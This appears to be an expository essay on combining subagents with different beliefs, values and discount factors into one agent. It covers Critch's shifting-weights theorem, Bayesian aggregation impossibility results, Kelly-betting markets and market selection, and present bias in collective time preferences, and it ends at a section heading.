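The imaginary agent in the mixed problem has one prior and one utility function, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. Its utility depends on the coin as well as on what happens in the world. Alice eating the whole cake is worth 30 if the coin picked Alice and 0 if it picked Bob, although the outcome is the same. Critch calls this hidden variable "merely a fiction" that ties what is true to what ought to happen. Nobody tossed a coin, and an observation could reveal how it landed only by favouring one subagent's predictions over the other's.

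You can remove the coin by letting the coalition care about the cake's colour. Suppose an agent thinks red and green are equally likely. It assigns a utility of 27 to Alice eating a whole red cake and 3 to her eating a whole green one, 3 to Bob eating a whole red cake and 27 to him eating a whole green one, and 20 to sharing. This agent ranks every policy exactly as the robot with equal initial weights does. An agent that thinks red is three times as likely as green gives the same ranking if it assigns 18 to Alice eating a red cake, 54 to Bob eating a green one, and suitable numbers to the other outcomes. You therefore can't tell from the coalition's choices which of these probabilities it holds. It also seems to prefer feeding red cakes to Alice, a preference neither owner has.

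Economists had already shown that a coalition cannot do much better. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) asked whether a group could choose like one of Savage's agents, with one set of probabilities and one utility function. They assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities. They also required the group to respect unanimous beliefs and make Pareto-optimal choices. A group can meet all these conditions only by adopting one member's beliefs and ignoring everyone else's.

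If Alice and Bob averaged their beliefs and their utilities in the cake example, the group would think the colours equally likely and always share the cake, although both of them would rather bet on its colour. Any other single belief about the colour would fail too, because neither person's utility depends on the colour.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached similar conclusions from Savage's axioms. If a group must prefer one option to another whenever all its members do, then, under some technical conditions, either its probabilities or its utility function must be those of one member. If the group must also prefer an option that some members prefer and the rest are indifferent about, no rule works unless the members have the same probabilities or the same utilities. Copying one member's preferences no longer works, because the group would have to follow the other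 members wherever that member was indifferent.

Critch's coalition escapes these results because it doesn't separate beliefs from values. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* examines this kind of escape in general. Savage's theory assumes that an outcome has the same utility whatever state the world is in. This is often wrong. The standard counterexample is that money may be worth less to you if you are dead. If utilities can depend on the state without restriction, the impossibility disappears, but choices no longer determine the group's probabilities, as with the two agents who differ about red cakes. Mongin thought this weakened the theory. He also tried an intermediate version that does determine the probabilities, but weaker forms of the impossibility returned.

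A group with ordinary probabilities and utilities of its own has to turn down some bets that all its members want. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) shows that if the group must also update by Bayes' rule and respect unanimity in a minimal sense, it has to combine its members' utilities by a weighted sum and their probabilities by a weighted geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them.

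Ordinary averaging fails because the result depends on whether you average before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose Exercise gives rain an 80% chance and Music gives it 20%, and then a dark cloud appears, which both consider three times as likely if rain is coming than if it isn't. If Ana averages their beliefs first, she starts at 50% and the cloud raises her estimate to 75%. If each subagent updates on the cloud first, they reach 92% and 43%, which average to 68%. The geometric average gives 75% in either order. A coalition that used it could look like a single agent, but Alice and Bob would always have to share.

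### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Perhaps the coalition should pass up such bets. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country with an old way of life, across a river from a rich neighbour that is modernising fast. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge if the people want one. Some want it because they expect an influx of foreign goods and people to end the old way of life. The rest want it because they expect a little convenience and no change to their way of life, since they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge.

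The cake bet fits this description. Alice and Bob both want to bet, but only because each expects to win. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet gives them 30 points in total, whereas sharing would have given them 40. A middleman could take up to 7 points from each of them in return for arranging the bet.

Ana's wet hikes are no better. With one shared belief about the weather, practising on dry days makes sense only if the weight on Exercise is at most 0.375, and hiking on wet days makes sense only if it is at least 0.6. So whatever the real chance of rain is, unless it is 0 or 100%, some other plan gives both subagents more on average. (The plan may need a coin toss.)

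Mongin also showed how easily such cases arise. They require only two people who disagree about some probability and want opposite things. Suppose one thinks there is a 60% chance of dry weather and the other thinks there is a 50% chance. Adding a die roll can put them on opposite sides of an even chance. The first gives a 54% chance that it is dry and a ten-sided die doesn't land on 1, while the second gives this a 45% chance. Both will then prefer a deal where the first gets what they want if this happens and the second gets what they want if it doesn't, rather than the reverse.

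*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test that separates bets from other deals. In one example, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and they bet each other a dollar on it. In another, Alice prefers apples, Bob prefers bananas, and they swap fruit. The two trades are mathematically the same, with the two possible outcomes for the oil price in place of the two fruits. But Alice and Bob can both be right about what they like, while Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil.

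A deal passes their test if everyone it affects prefers it, and if there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. Nobody has to actually hold that belief. The bet on oil fails because no single belief would make both sides want it. A start-up deal can pass even if the founder gives the company a 90% chance of success and the investor gives it 30%, because both would still want the deal if the investor also believed the chance was 90%.

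The cake bet fails because it would require Alice to think red more than two-thirds likely and Bob to think it less than one-third likely. Switching Ana from dry hikes to wet ones also fails, because Exercise would prefer the switch only if the chance of dry weather were below 29%, and Music only if it were above 50%.

Swapping the subagents' beliefs makes Exercise 80% sure of dry weather and Music 80% sure of rain. Both now prefer hiking when it is dry to hiking when it is wet, and this deal passes the test because they would still agree to it if they both put the chance of dry weather at 40%. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) gives a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the deal under each person's beliefs. The deal fails this test because Music would rather have the dry days for itself if it shared Exercise's confidence in dry weather.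 That seems too strict here, since hiking when it is dry is the obvious plan.

Mongin considered counting unanimity only where people agree about both probabilities and values. This would avoid the impossibility results, but he found that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Each privately tells an observer whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (counting zero as even) or odd. Anyone who drew a white ball will say odd, because it was probably the only one drawn. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is even.

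If the two people heard each other's answers, they would work this out too. Critch's theorem assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own, so it concerns disagreements that remain after this kind of exchange. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot disagree in this way if their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. The disagreements that matter for Critch's theorem must therefore come from different priors.

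The main reply to the charge of spurious unanimity is that Mongin's argument is about an outside observer who needs a reason to rank one option above another, such as the organisation that pays for the bridge, whereas Alice and Bob are choosing a policy for their own robot. Mongin treats citizens' right to decide for themselves as a separate principle, and thinks voters' mixed motives are a problem for it but do not overturn it. If the robot refuses to bet, Alice and Bob can both see a change that both would welcome. As Critch puts it, they must let the weights shift or "leave Pareto improvements on the table". Similarly, if two nations each think that a shared AI system wastes an opportunity, they may build separate ones and race each other.

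This reply seems right for separate owners who have already heard each other's arguments, provided the loser pays. It is weaker for Ana, who has to live with both subagents' results and can look at their beliefs from outside. It is also harder to see why her subagents would have different priors, since they have seen the same forecasts and remember the same Saturdays.

How to treat this disagreement depends on what a subagent's beliefs are. Gilboa and colleagues discuss the view that probabilities only help to describe someone's choices compactly, so there is no reason to treat differences in belief differently from differences in taste. They reject it for economics, partly because people ask experts what to expect but not what to like. But it is sometimes the natural view of subagents. If 80% and 20% are just numbers that fit Ana's odd habit of hiking in the rain, neither is a mistake she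 could correct. If they are beliefs in the ordinary sense, they cannot both be right, and she would do better to check the forecast.

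## How the weights move over time: a gridworld agent and a betting market

Suppose Exercise and Music disagree for a whole season instead of a single Saturday, with Exercise putting the chance of rain at 80% every week and Music putting it at 20%. Each dry Saturday multiplies Music's weight relative to Exercise's by four, and each wet one divides it by four. If the weights start equal and seven of the first ten Saturdays are dry, they end up at 256 to 1 in Music's favour. Ana has stopped hiking because Exercise didn't predict the dry weather, even though that is the weather Exercise likes best. It would take five wet Saturdays in a row to get her hiking again, so she would resume in rainy weather.

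So an efficient coalition whose subagents never change their minds can end up working for only one of them.

### The frozen lake

Desai and colleagues studied how the weights shift in a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves across a grid and earns a reward for reaching a goal. Their version has two goals and two principals, the parties the agent serves. One principal, whom I'll call the optimist, wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other, the pessimist, wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move fails with probability 0.2, sending the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't choose.

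The agent can always see where it is. The best move depends on its position and on the current weights, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The researchers found a policy using point-based value iteration, which works out good plans for a sample of possible beliefs (331 here) and uses those plans for the beliefs in between.

The first run of this policy was in a world where moves always succeed. The agent set off towards goal 2, in the top-right corner. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned downward towards goal 1. The optimist had given each success a probability of 1 and the pessimist 0.8, so each success multiplied the optimist's weight relative to the pessimist's by 1.25. Eight successes multiplied it by 1/0.8⁸, or about 6, which would raise the optimist's weight from 0.2 to 0.6.

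Eight successes in a row are not strong evidence. Under the pessimist's model they have a probability of about 17%, so on real ice the agent would make the same turn in about one in six runs, then turn back after its first slip.

In the second run the world was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. The optimist had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went for goal 2.

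The NIPS reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues found the test too small. One wanted more environments, including some where the agent cannot see everything, because the theory was built for that case. Another pointed out that the agent computes its policy from models it is given and never learns from rewards, so the work isn't really reinforcement learning. Both complaints seem fair. The two runs show that the program behaves as the theorem requires, but they give little evidence of how a larger system would behave.

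The reviewers' other doubts were about people. One thought that people often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that is unfair to them. Another suggested models that allow for imprecise probabilities, since people may be unable to give exact ones. A gridworld could not settle these questions, because its principals are just two sets of numbers.

### Beliefs of exactly zero

The first slip cut the optimist's weight to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. If the optimist had given each move a 99.9% chance of success instead of 100%, a slip would have divided its relative weight by 200, and 24 successes in a row would have made up for the loss.

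Suppose the agent slips on 1% of its moves. The optimist's "never" is much closer to that rate than the pessimist's 20%, but the optimist loses all its weight at the first slip, which comes after about 100 moves on average. If it were instead 99.9% sure that each move would succeed, it would lose some weight at each slip but gain more between slips, and would end up ahead of the pessimist in the long run.

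A coalition could protect its subagents by setting a minimum weight for each. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study a similar fix for a single learner that spreads its belief over several models of the world. Under Bayes' rule, the learner can reduce a model's weight to almost zero, and if that model later becomes true, the learner may take a very long time to recover. They alter the rule slightly so that no model's weight gets too close to zero, and the learner then adapts much faster when the world changes.

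For a coalition, though, a floor is wasteful by the subagents' own beliefs. Beforehand, the pessimist expects to gain from removing the floor, and the optimist expects to lose nothing because it thinks the situation where the floor would matter is impossible. A designer who doesn't trust the subagents' certainty might still want to keep the floor.

### Why the loser might back out

Both principals may be happy with the agent when they build it. Once it starts to favour one of them, Desai and colleagues warn, the other may be tempted to "end cooperation". To see how strong the temptation might be, they ran 100 simulations of the agent's future from every situation it had passed through in the two runs. They simulated the world as the losing principal believed it to be, and averaged the reward that principal would get.

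In the first run, the pessimist's estimate stayed high until the ninth frame, then fell sharply when the agent turned towards goal 1. In the second run, the optimist's estimate collapsed at the first slip.

The pessimist believes it has had bad luck, and nothing has proved it wrong. It still gives every move a 20% chance of a slip, which would give it all the weight. With three moves left before goal 1, it would put the chance of at least one slip at about 49%. In general, a subagent that keeps its beliefs expects its share of the weight to rise with each new observation, because it expects its predictions to come true. That gives a losing subagent some reason to stay in the coalition, at least while there is time left.

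The optimist has just seen something it thought impossible. The simulations assume that it still believes in a world without slips, which is implausible. But the agent isn't going to goal 1, whatever the optimist now believes.

The loser could ask to renegotiate, but the winner has no reason to agree unless the loser makes a threat. As long as both weights are positive, the rest of the policy is still Pareto-optimal by the subagents' current beliefs, so any change that helps the loser hurts the winner.

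A subagent's threats depend on what it would get by walking away, which Critch lists among the things his theorem leaves out. In the bet over the cake, Alice and Bob each expected 27 from giving a red cake to her and a green one to him. Suppose that either of them can unplug the robot after seeing the cake, and that they then fight over it and end up with a utility of 10 each. If the cake is red, Bob gets 0 by honouring the bet and 10 by unplugging the robot, so he would unplug it. Alice would do the same if the cake were green. Since both can foresee this, the best they can do is agree to share the cake, which gives each of them 20 instead of 27, even though neither unplugs the robot.

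Betting markets deal with this problem by collecting the stakes in advance, much as Dai's merging AIs could hand over their assets before the coin toss.

### Betting with Kelly's rule

Suppose Alice and Bob have $50 each and bet every week on whether Saturday will be dry. Alice always puts the chance at 70% and Bob always puts it at 50%. Each follows the Kelly criterion, staking the fraction of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If a bettor's beliefs are accurate, this rule makes their wealth grow faster over many bets than any other rule would.

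Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out what happens in such a market. The price at which the bets balance is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Here, a ticket that pays $1 if Saturday is dry costs 60 cents. Kelly's rule tells Alice to stake a quarter of her money on dry weather and Bob to stake a sixth of his on rain. If Saturday is dry, Alice ends up with $58.33 and Bob with $41.67. If it is wet, she has $37.50 and he has $62.50. (The calculation assumes that neither tries to influence the price, which is more realistic with many bettors than with two.)

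A dry Saturday multiplies Alice's wealth relative to Bob's by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a wet one multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. After any number of weeks, each bettor's share of the money is proportional to their initial share times the probability they gave to the full sequence of outcomes. This is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of belief, and the weights in Critch's theorem move the same way.

The match is exact because Kelly bettors have logarithmic utility. Suppose an efficient coalition divides a fixed sum between two subagents whose utility is the logarithm of what they get. It maximises

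w₁P₁ log c₁ + w₂P₂ log c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the two amounts. At the best split, w₁P₁/c₁ equals w₂P₂/c₂, so each subagent's share of the money equals its current share of the weight. With square-root utility, the larger weight gets more than its share.

If 70% of Saturdays really are dry, the logarithm of Alice's wealth relative to Bob's grows on average by

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

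a week. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. This looks small, but it compounds. Over 50 weeks it comes to about 4.1 nats, which makes Alice about 61 times as rich as Bob. The table shows her share if exactly 70% of the Saturdays are dry, and the chance that luck has left Bob richer anyway.

| Weeks | Alice's typical share | Chance that Bob is richer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 35% |
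| 50 | 98% | 8% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 2% |

Alice's belief happens to be exactly right. In general, the bettor whose probabilities are closest to the true ones wins. Closeness here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of nats a bettor loses each round to someone who knows the true probabilities. Overconfidence can increase this divergence more than underconfidence of the same size. If Alice believed 90% instead of 70%, she and Bob would both be wrong by 20 percentage points, but her divergence would be 0.154 and his 0.082. After 50 weeks, Bob would typically have about 97% of the money.

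### What the market learns

Alice and Bob never change their beliefs, but the price moves towards the belief of whoever is winning. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs chosen at random between 0 and 1. They bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of one half, and the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely. The event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest bettors at that point were those who believed its probability was about two thirds.

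They also proved a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an adversary. If you score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the price's total score is at most ln(1/w) below any bettor's, where w is that bettor's initial share of the wealth. For two bettors who start with equal wealth, the gap is at most 0.69 nats, however long they play. This is a strong argument for letting weights shift, because a coalition that forecasts with the weighted average of its subagents' beliefs will do almost as well as its best forecaster, without knowing in advance which one that is.

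The optimist's disaster on the ice has a counterpart in the betting market. A Kelly bettor who is certain of an outcome stakes all her money on it, so she goes broke the first time she is wrong. Many real bettors stake only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking half the recommended amount is the same as following the full rule with a belief halfway between your own and the market price. A bettor who is certain but stakes half loses only half her money when she is wrong, so she can keep betting.

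When all 100 bettors staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread after 150 rounds. The price also fluctuated more, because recent events had a larger effect on it. Subagents that bet this cautiously would be harder to eliminate, but the coalition would take longer to settle on the best forecaster.

Moving towards the price makes sense if other people know things that you don't. Critch suggests that subagents could trade information directly. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she might give up some of her weight in return for him telling her what it was.

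### Who survives in the long run

Economists have long argued that markets move money from people with bad forecasts to people with good ones, a claim known as the market selection hypothesis. Early results only partly supported it. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves at the same rate, people who maximise the expected logarithm of their returns end up with all the wealth, but if nobody does that, the best forecasters may lose. Sandroni (2000), who recounts this result in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let people choose how much to save and proved that among equally patient people, those who predict accurately drive out the rest.

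Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal way of dividing resources over time. They count someone as surviving if that person's consumption doesn't shrink towards zero for good. Survival depends only on patience and beliefs, so when everyone is equally patient, it depends on beliefs alone.

Their theorem assumes that total resources are bounded and that each person's utility function gets steeper without limit as their consumption approaches zero, as the logarithm and the square root do. It applies to complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible event, because trade in these markets leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes.

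Attitudes to risk affect how quickly Bob's share shrinks, but not whether it shrinks to nothing. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives the full argument. At an efficient split, moving a little from Alice to Bob doesn't change the weighted sum, so w₁P₁ times the value to Alice of a little more must equal w₂P₂ times its value to Bob. As Bob's forecasts fall further behind, P₂ becomes tiny compared with P₁, so a little more must become hugely more valuable to Bob than to Alice. Alice can never have more than the total, so the value to her of a little more can't fall towards zero. The value to Bob must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if his share shrinks to nothing. The argument doesn't depend on exactly how curved their utility functions are.

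If no bettor's forecast is exactly right, those whose forecasts are closest to the truth survive. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that if there is more than one survivor, control swings between them forever. Suppose half of all Saturdays are dry, but Alice believes 60% are and Bob believes 40% are, so their forecasts are equally wrong. Each dry Saturday multiplies the ratio of Alice's wealth to Bob's by 1.5, and each wet one divides it by 1.5. After 50 weeks, there is nearly an even chance that one of them has more than 90% of the money. Luck alone would make a coalition like this seem to change its mind for months at a time.

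Now suppose Exercise and Music learn from experience. Both consider the same few theories of the weather, one of which is true, and both update by Bayes' rule. They start with different priors but end up making the same predictions, so the weights stop moving. If Music gave the true theory a 40% chance at the start and Exercise gave it 10%, Music's weight relative to Exercise's ends up four times as large as it was. The coalition then acts like one agent with fixed weights, including some weight on Exercise's goal, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

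A subagent that learns can still lose its weight. In Blume and Easley's analysis, a trader with more unknowns to estimate learns more slowly, and this is enough to drive them out of the market even if they eventually learn the truth. Each extra unknown divides their wealth, relative to that of a trader with fewer unknowns, by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of time. This is much slower than the exponential decline of a trader whose beliefs stay wrong.

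Easley and colleagues give a general test for survival based on regret, which is how far the logarithm of a learner's wealth has fallen behind that of the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. A learner survives if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. Computer scientists usually consider regret excellent if it grows only with the logarithm of time, but a learner with such regret goes broke against a Bayesian who started with a short list of theories that included the true one. If every theory on the list is wrong, even slightly, the Bayesian goes broke instead. A subagent with strong theories about the world will therefore win if they are right, but will disappear if they are slightly wrong and it faces a more flexible rival.

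### When better forecasts don't win

Blume and Easley (2010) note in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* that selection can fail if markets are incomplete, if consumption grows too quickly, or if patience and beliefs are correlated. In the last case, extra patience can make up for worse forecasts.

Incomplete markets are probably the most serious exception for a coalition. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two equally patient people save by buying an asset from a third. The asset doubles their money. One saver knows this, but the other thinks the asset triples their money. The optimist saves more because they expect a higher return. The two savers start with equal wealth, but ten periods later the accurate one has less than 2% of their combined wealth. The accurate saver would like to bet against the other's optimism, but no available asset pays off if the optimist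 is wrong.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that this case isn't unusual. When some bets are unavailable, a range of different beliefs would lead a person to make the same trades, so survival doesn't depend on which of those beliefs the person holds. They also construct economies where someone who is both less patient and wrong survives and affects prices. The parts of one agent may well be in this position. If Exercise and Music can only swap whole Saturdays in advance, they can't bet on the weather, so neither gains any days by being right about it.

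Growth matters because it changes how much people value an extra dollar. Suppose Alice's utility is the logarithm of her consumption and Bob's is the square root of his. As both get richer, an extra dollar loses value faster for her than for him, so an efficient plan shifts consumption towards him. If Alice's belief is 70%, Bob's is 50% and the true frequency is 70%, Blume and Easley's formula implies that Bob's share approaches 100% when total consumption grows by more than about 18% a week. Alice's consumption still grows without limit, so she has less reason to complain than people whose consumption falls towards zero in a market of fixed size.

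Selection also takes time. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), traders die and new ones replace them. Traders with better beliefs die before they can profit from those beliefs, while traders who got rich by being right about the past set the price. The same could happen within one agent if its subagents come and go. If the Exercise subagent would disappear after two months without a hike, an unlucky spring could eliminate it even if its forecast for the whole year was accurate.

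## Subagents with different patience

Subagents that agree about the weather and about how good a trip would be can still disagree about how long to wait for one. Suppose Ana can take a weekend away this month or a longer trip next month. Her two subagents, Spender and Saver, differ only in patience. Both value the weekend at 10 and the longer trip at 13.5.

Economists usually model patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of an outcome once for every period of delay. Saver's factor is 0.9 a month, so 10 points next month are worth 9 to it now, and 10 points in two months are worth 8.1. Spender's factor is 0.5, so the same rewards are worth 5 and 2.5 to it.

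With this kind of discounting, called exponential, the passage of time alone never changes which option a subagent prefers. Spender treats 13.5 a month later as worth 6.75, so it prefers the earlier 10 whether the choice is about this month or next year. Saver treats it as worth 12.15, so it always prefers to wait.

### How averaging reverses a plan

If the two have equal weights, the coalition multiplies each future outcome by the average of their discounts.

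| Months of delay | Spender | Saver | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.43 |

A weekend now scores 10 and a longer trip next month scores 13.5 × 0.70 = 9.45, so Ana takes the weekend. Suppose she will have the same choice again next month. Today she scores that weekend at 10 × 0.70 = 7 and the longer trip a month after it at 13.5 × 0.53 = 7.16, so she plans to wait for the longer trip. But when next month comes, she averages again, gets 10 and 9.45, and takes the weekend instead.

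Spender cares so little about anything two months away that Saver largely decides what Ana plans for then, but Spender starts to care as the date approaches. Ana is therefore more impatient about the present than about the future, which is called present bias. Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that present bias appears whenever a coalition maximises a weighted sum of the discounted utilities of exponential discounters who have the same utility function but different discount factors. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coalition multiplies the value of an outcome t periods away by exactly 1/(1 + t). This is called hyperbolic discounting, and psychologists had fitted the curve to the choices of animals and people long before anyone derived it from a group.

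The reversals can leave the agent much worse off than if it had kept to its plan. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses every day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. When the two objectives are added together, working every day is worth 3.0. The best plan is to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.2. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it makes the same calculation, and it ends up playing every day, which is worth 1.0.

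Other people could also profit from Ana's changes of mind. She would pay a small fee now to swap next month's weekend for the longer trip, and another fee next month to swap back. If she foresaw this, she might buy a non-refundable ticket instead, which is one of Schelling's tricks.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

The main theorem in the published 2015 version of *Collective Dynamic Choice* rules out every way of combining two subagents except averaging, under certain assumptions. It assumes that all members experience the same stream of outcomes and discount it exponentially, and that each has a smooth utility function that rises with consumption. It also assumes that the coalition ranks streams by a smooth utility function and prefers one stream to another whenever all its members do.

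Finally, the coalition must be time-consistent, which Jackson and Yariv define by two conditions. Adding the same first period to the start of two streams must not change which one the coalition prefers, and periods in which two streams are identical must not affect its choice between them. A coalition that meets all these requirements must use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, it must also use that member's utility function, which makes the member a dictator.

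A constant compromise factor can make Ana reject a deal that both her subagents want. Suppose she stops averaging month by month and uses a constant factor of 0.7. Her discounts are now 0.7 and 0.49, and she never reverses a plan. She can take a deal that gains 4.7 points now, loses 14 next month and gains 10 the month after. Spender values it at 4.7 − 7 + 2.5 = 0.2 and Saver at 4.7 − 12.6 + 8.1 = 0.2, so both want it. Ana values it at 4.7 − 9.8 + 4.9 = −0.2 and turns it down. Spender likes the deal for its early gain and Saver for its late one. A similar deal exists for any constant factor between two members' factors. Such deals need at least three periods, so a coalition facing only two could use the average factor without this problem.

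Jackson and Yariv point out that the proof resembles older results about groups that disagree on probabilities. Dates replace states of the world, and discount factors replace probabilities.

Voting doesn't help either. In their example, three members have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 and vote on three streams like these:

| Stream | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
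|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Different majorities prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. The members with the highest and lowest discount factors outvote the middle member on the choice between A and B, so the middle member does not always decide the outcome.

### Sixty planners in a laboratory

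*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) tested how people choose for others who differ in patience. Sixty people at a UCLA laboratory each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. After each round, a computer paired them at random and paid each as a member of the other's group.

The experimenters assigned the group members discount factors and used them to convert delayed rewards into cents, so nobody had to wait. In one pair of choices, the first member had a factor of 0.2, the second had 0.9, and the third got 80 cents regardless of the choice. A reward of 105 now gave the first two members 105 cents each, while 160 a period later gave them 32 and 144. When both rewards were delayed by one more period, the earlier one gave them 21 and 95 and the later one 6 and 130. A planner who maximises the total payoff picks the earlier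 reward in the first case and the later one in the second, and more than a third of the planners made these two choices.

Across all such pairs, 75% of the sixty planners were present-biased, only one was consistent, and the rest were biased towards the future or showed no clear pattern. Just under a third of the planners chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality.

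The study is good evidence about how people divide money, but weaker evidence about how they handle time. In the main sessions the planners saw only the final payoffs, so they had no reason to think of the second choice as a delayed version of the first. However, control sessions that showed the delays as coloured tokens, with a different exchange rate for each member, produced much the same choices. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, make the more basic objection that no planner made a plan, lived through its first period and then had a chance to change it, so the study could not show whether anyone would reverse a plan.

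### Keeping the weights of the first plan

Millner and Heal's objection also applies to the theorem. They separate three properties that are easy to confuse because a single exponential discounter has all three. An agent is time-consistent if it still wants to follow its plan when the time comes. It is stationary if, at any one date, delaying two options equally never changes which it prefers. It is time-invariant if it ranks possible futures the same way at every date. Any two of these properties imply the third.

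Jackson and Yariv's proof shows that a coalition without a dictator cannot be stationary. If it is also time-invariant, meaning that it goes back to the same weights at every date, it must therefore be inconsistent. A coalition whose weights change over time can be consistent, but only if they change in the right way. Millner and Heal prove that a coalition maximising a weighted sum stays consistent if and only if each member's weight after t periods is proportional to

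initial weight × (discount factor)ᵗ.

When Ana makes her first plan, an outcome two months away counts for 0.5 × 0.25 through Spender and 0.5 × 0.81 through Saver. A month later, the outcome is one month away, so Spender multiplies its value by 0.5 and Saver by 0.9. For it to count for as much as before, the subagents' weights must change to 0.25 and 0.45, or 0.36 and 0.64 when rescaled to add up to one. With these weights, Ana multiplies the value of an outcome one month away by 0.76. The longer trip scores 10.2 against 10 for the weekend, so she waits as planned.

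Every month multiplies Saver's weight relative to Spender's by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Saver has about 95% of the weight after five months and 99.7% after ten.

This is the same arithmetic as the shift of weight towards better predictors. Spender behaves like a perfectly patient subagent that sees a 50% chance each month that the world will end, and Saver behaves like one that sees a 10% chance. Each month that the world survives, Saver's forecast is the more accurate one.

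A coalition that resets its weights every month can waste utility as well as break plans. Suppose Ana can have 10 points now or 14.5 next month, and in five months she can have 30 points immediately or 40.5 a month later. If her two subagents' weights are reset to equal before each choice, she waits for the 14.5 and later takes the 30. Today, both subagents would prefer that she take the 10 and later wait for the 40.5.

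| Plan | Value to Spender | Value to Saver |
|---|---|---|
| Wait now, take the 30 later | 8.2 | 30.8 |
| Take the 10 now, wait later | 10.6 | 31.5 |

Spender's preferences should therefore count for more in early decisions and Saver's in later ones. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the same rule for a group that saves and consumes from a common pool. The group gradually gives more weight to its patient members because that is the efficient way to share, much as patient traders end up with the wealth in a market.

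An agent has to keep track of time to follow the rule. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice and Bob, who each earn $3 million a year from a hotel they own. For a one-off cost of $1 million each, they could expand it and each earn $6 million in every later year. Alice, with a discount factor of 2/3, would expand at once, and Bob, with 1/3, never would. The plan with the highest total value is to wait exactly two years and then expand. A manager who redid the calculation every year would never expand, because the best plan would always be to wait two more years. Bahmani and colleagues prove that some optimal plan needs no memory beyond a count of the steps taken, and eventually does whatever the most patient owner wants.

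Some evidence suggests that consistency helps in practice. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a game-playing program with hyperbolic discounting scored higher in 33 of 50 Atari games when its policy was time-consistent than when it was not. That may be partly because a program that sticks to its first plan grows more patient as the game goes on, and a game's score counts late points as much as early ones.

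A coalition could instead keep its preferences stationary by giving up expected utility. Suppose a reward will arrive either now or in two months, with equal chances. Spender finds this as good as a reward that is sure to arrive in 0.68 months, and Saver finds it as good as one that is sure to arrive in 0.95 months. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that a group can respect unanimity and stationarity without a dictator if it averages these equivalent delays instead of the utilities. But the result covers only choices about when a single reward arrives, and the group's preferences generally violate the independence axiom.

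### What Spender thinks ten months later

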